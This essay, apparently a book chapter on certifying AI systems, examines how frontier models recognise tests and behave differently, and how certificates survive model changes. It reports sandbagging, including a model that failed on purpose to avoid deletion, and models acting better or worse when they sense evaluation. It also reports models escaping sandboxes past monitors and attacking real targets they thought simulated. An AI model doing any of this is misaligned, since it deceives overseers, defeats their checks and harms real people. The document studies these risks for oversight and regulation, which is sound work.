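Every certification test assumes that a product behaves in service as it does on the test bench. This is a safe assumption for an aircraft part, which can't tell a test from a flight, but frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. If the maintenance agent worked differently when nobody was checking, thirty thousand correct drafts would be weak evidence of how it would behave in service.

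### Why bench tests work for aircraft parts

To test a flap position sensor, engineers chill, shake and soak it and compare its readings with the flap's true position. Cold and vibration affect the sensor in the same way in a laboratory as on a wing, so engineers who reproduce the conditions also reproduce the behaviour. They may miss a condition, such as a vibration that occurs on only one type of aircraft. But the sensor can't detect that it is being tested, so it can't behave differently for that reason.

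Conventional software could contain code that detects when it is being tested, but the aviation standards make such code hard to hide. An assessor who tries to trace the code to a requirement will find none that calls for checking whether the computer is in a laboratory.

### The car that detected its test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect the test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency found that nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

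Repeating the laboratory test on more cars would not have revealed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable analysers on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

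Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect emissions tests, and investigators could find it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because its training material includes exams, benchmarks and articles about testing AI. It might recognise a test from an implausibly tidy folder or a company that doesn't exist. What it has learned is spread through its weights, where no assessor can trace it.

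### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it. The easiest way to measure it is to read the reasoning that many models write before they act, and count how often it mentions a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

Researchers can also show a model records of tests and of real use and ask it which is which. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, did this with 1,000 records. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks, where human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also guessed "test" too often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used records of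 the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These records let the researchers separate the effect of an unrealistic task from that of an unrealistic computer environment.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can give a very different result from reading its output for signs that it has noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions.

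The third method changes the model's internal signals. While a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many tests and over many real tasks, and take the difference:

v = average during tests − average during real use.

They then subtract a multiple of v from the signals while the model works, which should weaken its recognition of the test, or add one to strengthen it. This is called steering. If the model behaves worse after the subtraction, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

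### What testers found in late 2026

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. In 96 per cent of episodes in one alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, the model considered whether it was being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports this figure from work that AISI summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have concluded that it was being tested, and a careful model might also consider the possibility during real work. But the figure shows that testers could rarely assume the possibility hadn't occurred to it.

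Anthropic's measurement was stricter. An investigator with tools for reading internal signals examined records of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signals connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the company's documentation that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of records and Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. This omission is serious because a reviewer can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is wrong.

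Anthropic accepts that the problem weakens its conclusions. It says the suspicion Mythos 5.2 expressed makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and also relied on monitoring during training, internal records, outside tests and studies of the model's workings. In August, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation of its risk report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

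The trend appears at more than one company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it

A model's awareness that it is being tested invalidates the result only if it changes what the model does. Similarly, a pilot who knows that a flight is a test may still fly as usual. Researchers can look for a change in behaviour by altering the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

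In some results, models behaved better when they recognised a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse when researchers suppressed its internal signals of a test.

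OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

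The models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of attempts where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

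These two percentages show only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong one substantially worsened them. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test can change behaviour, although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

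Training can also produce a model that misbehaves only when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. When a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, the model refused, as an ordinary Claude would. When the researchers added a prompt saying its work would be graded, and made the grader visible, they could get it to comply.

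Awareness of being tested makes some models look safer than they are and others more dangerous, so an assessor can't apply a standard correction. A test may still rank models usefully. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking isn't enough for certification, which has to establish that a product meets a fixed limit.

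### What hidden awareness does to a clean record

Consider the worst case for an assessor, a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share a of test cases, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate m, the testers will observe:

observed rate = (1 − a) × m.

Suppose a model recognises 96 per cent of tests and never fails in those, but fails in one of every 100 cases where it does not suspect a test. Testers would see one failure in 2,500 cases. If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would fail there 25 times as often. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure would normally support an upper limit of one failure in 1,000. Here, only the roughly 120 tests that the model did not recognise would be informative, and they would support a limit of one in 40.

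Nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. Testers also can't solve the problem by discarding every case in which the model mentions a test. The remaining cases would still include those where it recognised the test without mentioning it, and might be mostly simple tasks with few signs of being a test.

A model may also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on tests of dangerous abilities. This matters for any safety case that claims a model is incapable of something. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could sandbag on a person's instructions or by its own choice.

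### When a model mistakes the real world for a test

An AI agent that mistakes the real world for a test can be dangerous, whereas Volkswagen's software would only have made the car run cleanly if it had mistaken a road for a laboratory. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

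In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This is sound advice for certification too, where a developer might dismiss a failed test because the model "knew it wasn't real". A model that is often wrong about what is real could mistake real use for a simulation and behave the same way.

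### Realistic tests and monitoring in service

One remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal records and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For an agent's task, another language model simulates the software tools' replies. If those replies are inconsistent, for example if a file changes length between two readings, the agent may recognise that the setting is artificial.

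OpenAI acknowledges that a new generation of models may recognise a setting as a test even if the previous generation did not. Testers must therefore keep improving their tests just to keep them as convincing as before. Safety also limits how realistic a test can be. A tester can build a convincing copy of an airline's maintenance database, but can't give an unproven agent control of the real one to see whether it sabotages an aircraft.

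Monitoring a system in service avoids the need for a convincing imitation of real use, and is the closest equivalent to the portable analysers that detected Volkswagen's excess emissions on the road. But it exposes people to the system before the evidence is complete, and a rare failure may take years to appear.

A model may also detect the monitor. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, with a monitor that saw only actions, 45 per cent of the model's attempted escapes succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex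 actions.

### Examining the model's workings as evidence

An examiner who could read a model's internal signals wouldn't have to rely on how it behaves in tests, much as an investigator who reads Volkswagen's code doesn't need to drive the car. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to these signals, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in all of them. An approval regime could require applicants to grant that access.

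The methods are not yet reliable enough to support a certificate on their own. An engineer who reads a line of code that checks the steering wheel knows what it does, but a researcher who finds the pattern of numbers v knows only that it tends to accompany tests. The pattern may also accompany formal language or difficult questions, so subtracting it could change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

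Steering that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have been too weak. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal recognition of a test doesn't necessarily predict whether it will mention the test or how much its output will change. Steering also had much less effect on a family of larger models than on smaller ones, so it may be less useful for testing frontier systems.

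*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the methods on a model built to produce a marker when it recognised a test. Telling the model in a prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, while altering its internal signals worked less well. Telling it that it was in deployment also had much less effect, perhaps because people can still test a deployed model. Planting a behaviour is useful because researchers then know the right answer and can measure how often a method misses it.

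### Results that would restore confidence

No single result would make test evidence dependable again, but several together could support a bounded claim:

| Result | What it would establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't separate tests from real records better than chance, even after training to do so | The tests contain no cue it can use | Whether it is hiding the ability |
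| Its behaviour stays within a limit set in advance when researchers strengthen or suppress its awareness | Recognition has little effect on this behaviour | Whether the steering was strong enough |
| The same methods find planted test-dependent behaviour in models of similar size | The methods can detect the problem | Whether natural cases resemble planted ones |
| Testers predict failure rates in real use before release, and the predictions hold for several models | The tests predict common failures | Whether they predict rare, severe ones |

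Hsu and Arnesen's work begins to address the last row, since OpenAI now directly tracks the gap between tests and use. An airline could use a test to predict how often the maintenance agent's drafts will be wrong, then compare that prediction with inspectors' findings over several months. Nobody could check a prediction about loss of control this way without risking an actual loss of control.

### A system better than its examiners at spotting tests

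If a system can tell tests from real use more accurately than the test designers can, the designers can't confirm that a test is realistic. A scenario that convinces all of them may still contain a cue that only the system notices. If the system recognises the test but keeps that out of its written reasoning, the designers won't know that the test failed to convince it.

If a system can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them provides almost no evidence that it is safe. An assessor might begin 60 per cent confident that the system is safe, and believe that an unsafe one would behave perfectly in every test and misbehave only later. Either system would pass, so after a million clean tests the assessor should still be 60 per cent confident. A failed test would still be informative, so an authority could use testing to refuse approval but not to grant it.

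Examiners could try to make real use resemble a test, so that the system can't reliably tell when it is unmonitored. Random tax audits rely on similar uncertainty. This might deter small, repeated abuses, since an examiner can fake opportunities for them, for example by forging an email from a bank. It would work less well against a single irreversible act, because some opportunities, such as control of a country's power grid, are too large to fake.

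Approval would have to rest on evidence that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation, such as a proof, an understanding of its workings, or physical limits that hold whatever it tries to do. A superintelligence confined to proposing taxi routes might be approved on the basis of its monitor and brakes, if it had no other way to act. To approve one with broad access to the world, examiners would need to understand its internal workings far better than they understand those of today's models.

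## Whether a certificate can outlast changes to the system

Tests, proofs and studies of a system's internal workings provide evidence about the specific version examined. An aircraft computer's approval therefore identifies its configuration, including the software version. Developers change general AI systems often, and some of these systems also change while people use them. After a change, the certificate remains useful only if someone can show that the old evidence still applies.

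### What can change after approval

Suppose a regulator has approved the airline's maintenance agent to draft inspection closures for a mechanic to release. The developer might then retrain the model, which changes its weights, or rewrite the standing instructions it receives before every task. The airline might give the agent a new tool or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on the airline's own records). A supplier might update the surrounding software, such as the document search or the filters on the agent's output. The agent might also keep notes on earlier jobs and read them before later ones.

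Regulators differ on which changes reopen an approval. The FAA wants every new version of a learned system assessed. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a maker generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

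Nobody wrote these rules with such agents in mind. The table shows how they would probably apply to the airline's agent, and to similar agents in medicine and in a high-risk use under EU law:

| Change | FAA | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Reopens | Usually reopens, unless the FDA approved the change in advance | Reopens if unplanned and compliance or purpose changes |
| New instructions | Reopens, as a new version | Reopens if safety could change significantly | Same test as for weights |
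| New tool, such as permission to close records | Reopens | Reopens | Almost certainly reopens |
| Growing memory | No accepted method | Unclear | Unclear, unless planned in the original assessment |
| Supplier's update to search or filters | Reopens | Depends on the effect, which the maker may not know | Depends on the effect |
| User's fine-tuning | Reopens | Reopens if safety could change significantly | May reopen, with the user now counted as the provider |

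Memory is the hardest case. If an agent notes that one supervisor accepts photographs in place of a signature, and reads that note before every job, its behaviour changes although its weights don't. The whole system then behaves more like what the FAA calls learning AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a similar gap in the rules for medical devices. Makers must verify a released product again when they change its design, but a generative system's performance can drift without any distinct change. Nannini and colleagues read the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as covering accumulated memory, and identify the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a problem for agent providers.

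### Reassessing every version

The FAA's answer is the simplest, but it limits how often a designer can update a system, as the FAA acknowledges.

Traceability limits how much has to be retested when conventional software changes. If engineers lower a flap controller's airspeed limit, they can follow the links from that requirement to the affected code and tests, and argue that the rest is unaffected. A neural network has no such links, and retraining can change most of its weights at once, so the developer has to repeat nearly all the tests.

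For the maintenance agent, that means another 30,000 correct drafts to support a limit of one wrong draft in 10,000. If inspectors can check 10,000 drafts a month, the airline can approve a new version every three months at best. Testing the new version on old inspection records would be faster, but those records are no longer an independent test if the developer trained on them or used them to choose between versions.

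The FAA suggests that systems that learn in service may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. Airline pilots already undergo periodic checks. But if an authority examines a system once a year and the system becomes unsafe at a random moment, it will operate unsafely for six months on average before the next examination. This delay matters less for pilots, whose skills usually fade slowly, than for a system that could learn something dangerous overnight and pass it to every copy. Such a system would need examinations so frequent that recurrent certification became continuous monitoring.

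### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets a medical device maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them in December 2022. The 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance keeps the plan's basic parts, which are the planned changes, the methods and an impact assessment.

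One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor for intensive care. Its AI model reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original device detects 90 per cent of emergencies and that the plan allows a new version to be at most 2 percentage points worse. The plan might then look like this:

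| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain on more data from the same kinds of signals; reduce false alarms; detect at least 88 per cent of emergencies |
| Modification protocol | How to collect the data, keep test patients out of the training, retrain the model, decide whether it passes, and inform hospitals |
| Impact assessment | Staff should respond better with fewer false alarms; the main risk is a missed emergency, which the 88 per cent limit controls |

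Suppose the retrained model detects 89.5 per cent of 2,000 emergencies in the test. The maker has to allow for luck, so it calculates a lower bound at 95 per cent confidence:

0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.884.

The lower bound is above 88 per cent, so the model passes. With only 500 emergencies, the same score would give a lower bound of about 87.2 per cent, and the model would fail. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can release the new version, update the labelling and record the change in its own quality system.

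In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This could make the device more useful, but the maker needs a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions and the maker wants to advertise the new ability. A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, so it must apply again.

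In the monitor example, the maker compares each new version with the original device, which is a useful safeguard. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each lost 2 points could reduce detection from 90 to 70 per cent without any update failing.

The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and it advises makers to limit how far these updates can go. This is more permissive than the FAA's position on learning systems. But the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific, testable changes, and every change must stay within the device's intended use.

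### Change plans for general models

A general model is much harder to fit into such a plan. Retraining often produces abilities that nobody planned. An agent can use an ability that its maker never advertises, whereas the intensive care monitor could only sound an alarm, whatever else its model had learned.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA noted that medical devices that use generative AI may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the changes could involve prompts, document retrieval and guardrails as well as the model, and makers may find them difficult to specify fully in advance. One option is to repeat the device's original tests after each change and compare the results. That would reveal a lost ability, but not a dangerous new one that the original tests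 didn't cover.

Many device makers would also depend on another company's model and might not know when it had changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering responses that range from internal record-keeping to authorisation before each change. Model developers could also give the agency confidential files about their models, including any commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to these files in their applications, but submitting a file wouldn't mean the model was approved for any medical use.

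The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency's device centre has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That reluctance is reasonable where a failure could kill somebody before the monitoring detects it.

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act has a version of the change plan. If a high-risk system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But most providers of Annex III systems carry out that assessment themselves. A provider can therefore write its own plan, approve it, and later decide whether a change falls outside it. In the US, the FDA has to approve a device maker's plan.

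Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all a provider's duties, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The threshold for "substantial" change remains uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on this.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough measure of size. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on three million fragments of text takes about:

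6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is nearly two million times below the threshold, yet much smaller amounts of training can change how safely a model behaves.

### Small changes that undo safety training

In 2023 a team led by Princeton University researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less severely.

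The effects of further training can also spread beyond its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. A reviewer who looked only at the amount of data or its subject could not have predicted this difference.

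These experiments used older models, and most customers don't train on harmful examples. Developers can also screen the data and test the fine-tuned model. But the original model's certificate can't automatically cover the fine-tuned one. If the airline trains its agent on maintenance records, somebody has to test whether the agent still refuses to falsify one, even if none of the records involve falsification.

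An approval is more likely to outlast changes to the model if the safety evidence concerns equipment outside it. The taxiing aircraft's monitor and brakes don't change when the developer updates the model, so much of the evidence about them remains valid. The developer still has to check whether the new model makes the same errors as the monitor more often than the old one did.

### Model releases and certification times

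In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball estimates that new frontier models used to appear every six to nine months, and that the interval fell to three or four months after developers learned to train models to reason. He thinks automated AI research could reduce it to one or two months. The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified version of an existing type takes three to five years.

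| Interval between models | Newer models released during a five-year review |
|---|---|
| 6 to 9 months | About 7 to 10 |
| 3 to 4 months | 15 to 20 |
| 1 to 2 months | 30 to 60 |

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because an aircraft review covers much more than software and nobody proposes a five-year review for each model. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days. At that speed, one team could keep up with a developer that releases a model every three or four months, but monthly releases would require two or three reviews to run at once.

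An operator also doesn't need the newest model. Airlines fly with approved computers that are decades old, and the maintenance agent could use the same weights for years. This works if the airline has its own copy or the developer promises to keep the old version available. The airline may then have to go without improvements, including fixes for security flaws that attackers have learned to exploit.

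AI-assisted research is likely to widen the gap because it speeds up development more than review. OpenAI reported that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped it improve the training of later versions and support their deployment. Reviewers can use AI too, but it can't speed up the collection of some evidence. For example, an airline can't observe in summer how an agent handles winter faults.

Suppose development and review each take four months, and half of the review is spent watching the system in real use. If AI doubles the speed of everything except that observation, development would take two months and review three. Each new system would then be ready before the review of the previous one had finished.

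Regulators also take time to write rules. The FDA published its first paper on change plans in April 2019 and its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could take several months or years.

### Whether self-improvement could fit a change plan

A certificate could cover limited self-improvement. The taxiing system might retrain its model every night on the day's images, keeping the same inputs, outputs and airports. Separate software would test the new model on unseen data, release it only if it passed, and restore the old version if problems appeared. The model would have no access to the test or the software running it.

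When a system designs its own successor, the developer can't describe improvements that nobody has found yet, and tests written for today's abilities may miss new ones. The successor may also recognise the tests.

The number of attempts creates a further problem. Suppose a test gives an unsafe candidate a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the system produces 20 such candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

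1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An automated research system could produce thousands of candidates, so the plan would have to limit the number of attempts or require the developer to choose one candidate, then test it once on new data.

Small risks also accumulate over successive versions. If each new version has a 1 per cent chance of losing a safety property without anyone noticing, the chance that the property survives 50 versions is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. A person might take years to produce 50 versions, but an automated system could do it much faster.

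Ball considers it possible that automated research will lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. A plan approved at the start could hardly describe the system at the end, but it could specify when the process must stop, for example when a version gains a new kind of ability, requests more computing power, or changes the software that tests it. The authority would then review that version before the work continued. The approval would cover a limited stretch of self-improvement, and it would depend on the developer being able to recognise the stopping point and enforce it.

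### Approving the developer or approving each version

An authority that can't keep up with new versions could approve the developer's process instead of each version. The FDA tried this idea in a pilot programme that began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung. Companies that demonstrated good software practices would have faced a lighter review of individual products. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation.

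Ball doubts that officials could write good technical standards for frontier AI now, but he wants auditors to verify that companies follow their own published safety plans. He compares this with financial audits, which he estimates cost public companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average. His proposal is weaker than financial auditing in one respect, because financial auditors check every company against shared accounting principles that a separate body writes, whereas an AI auditor would check each developer against rules the developer chose. Like a management-system certificate, a clean audit would not establish that any model is safe.

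A large advantage of process approval is that one approval can cover many versions. But, as with the EU's process duties, a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. Approving each version addresses this problem directly but causes delay.

Under the FDA's system, a maker with an approved change plan must also run a quality system. For devices that need the agency's strictest form of approval, the FDA must reject the plan if the maker's manufacturing controls don't meet the rules. The quality system gives the agency a reason to trust the maker's tests, while the plan limits which products the maker can approve using those tests.

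The airline's regulator could likewise let the developer release retrained versions of the maintenance agent under a plan, provided that each version had the same tools, drafted the same kinds of record and passed tests on newly inspected aircraft. Letting the agent close records without a mechanic would need a new approval, even if its weights stayed the same.

This division works because the regulator can learn from mistakes in the drafts and fix a process that produces too many of them. It would not work for a developer's first superintelligence if, as Russell fears, people couldn't recover from that system's mistakes.
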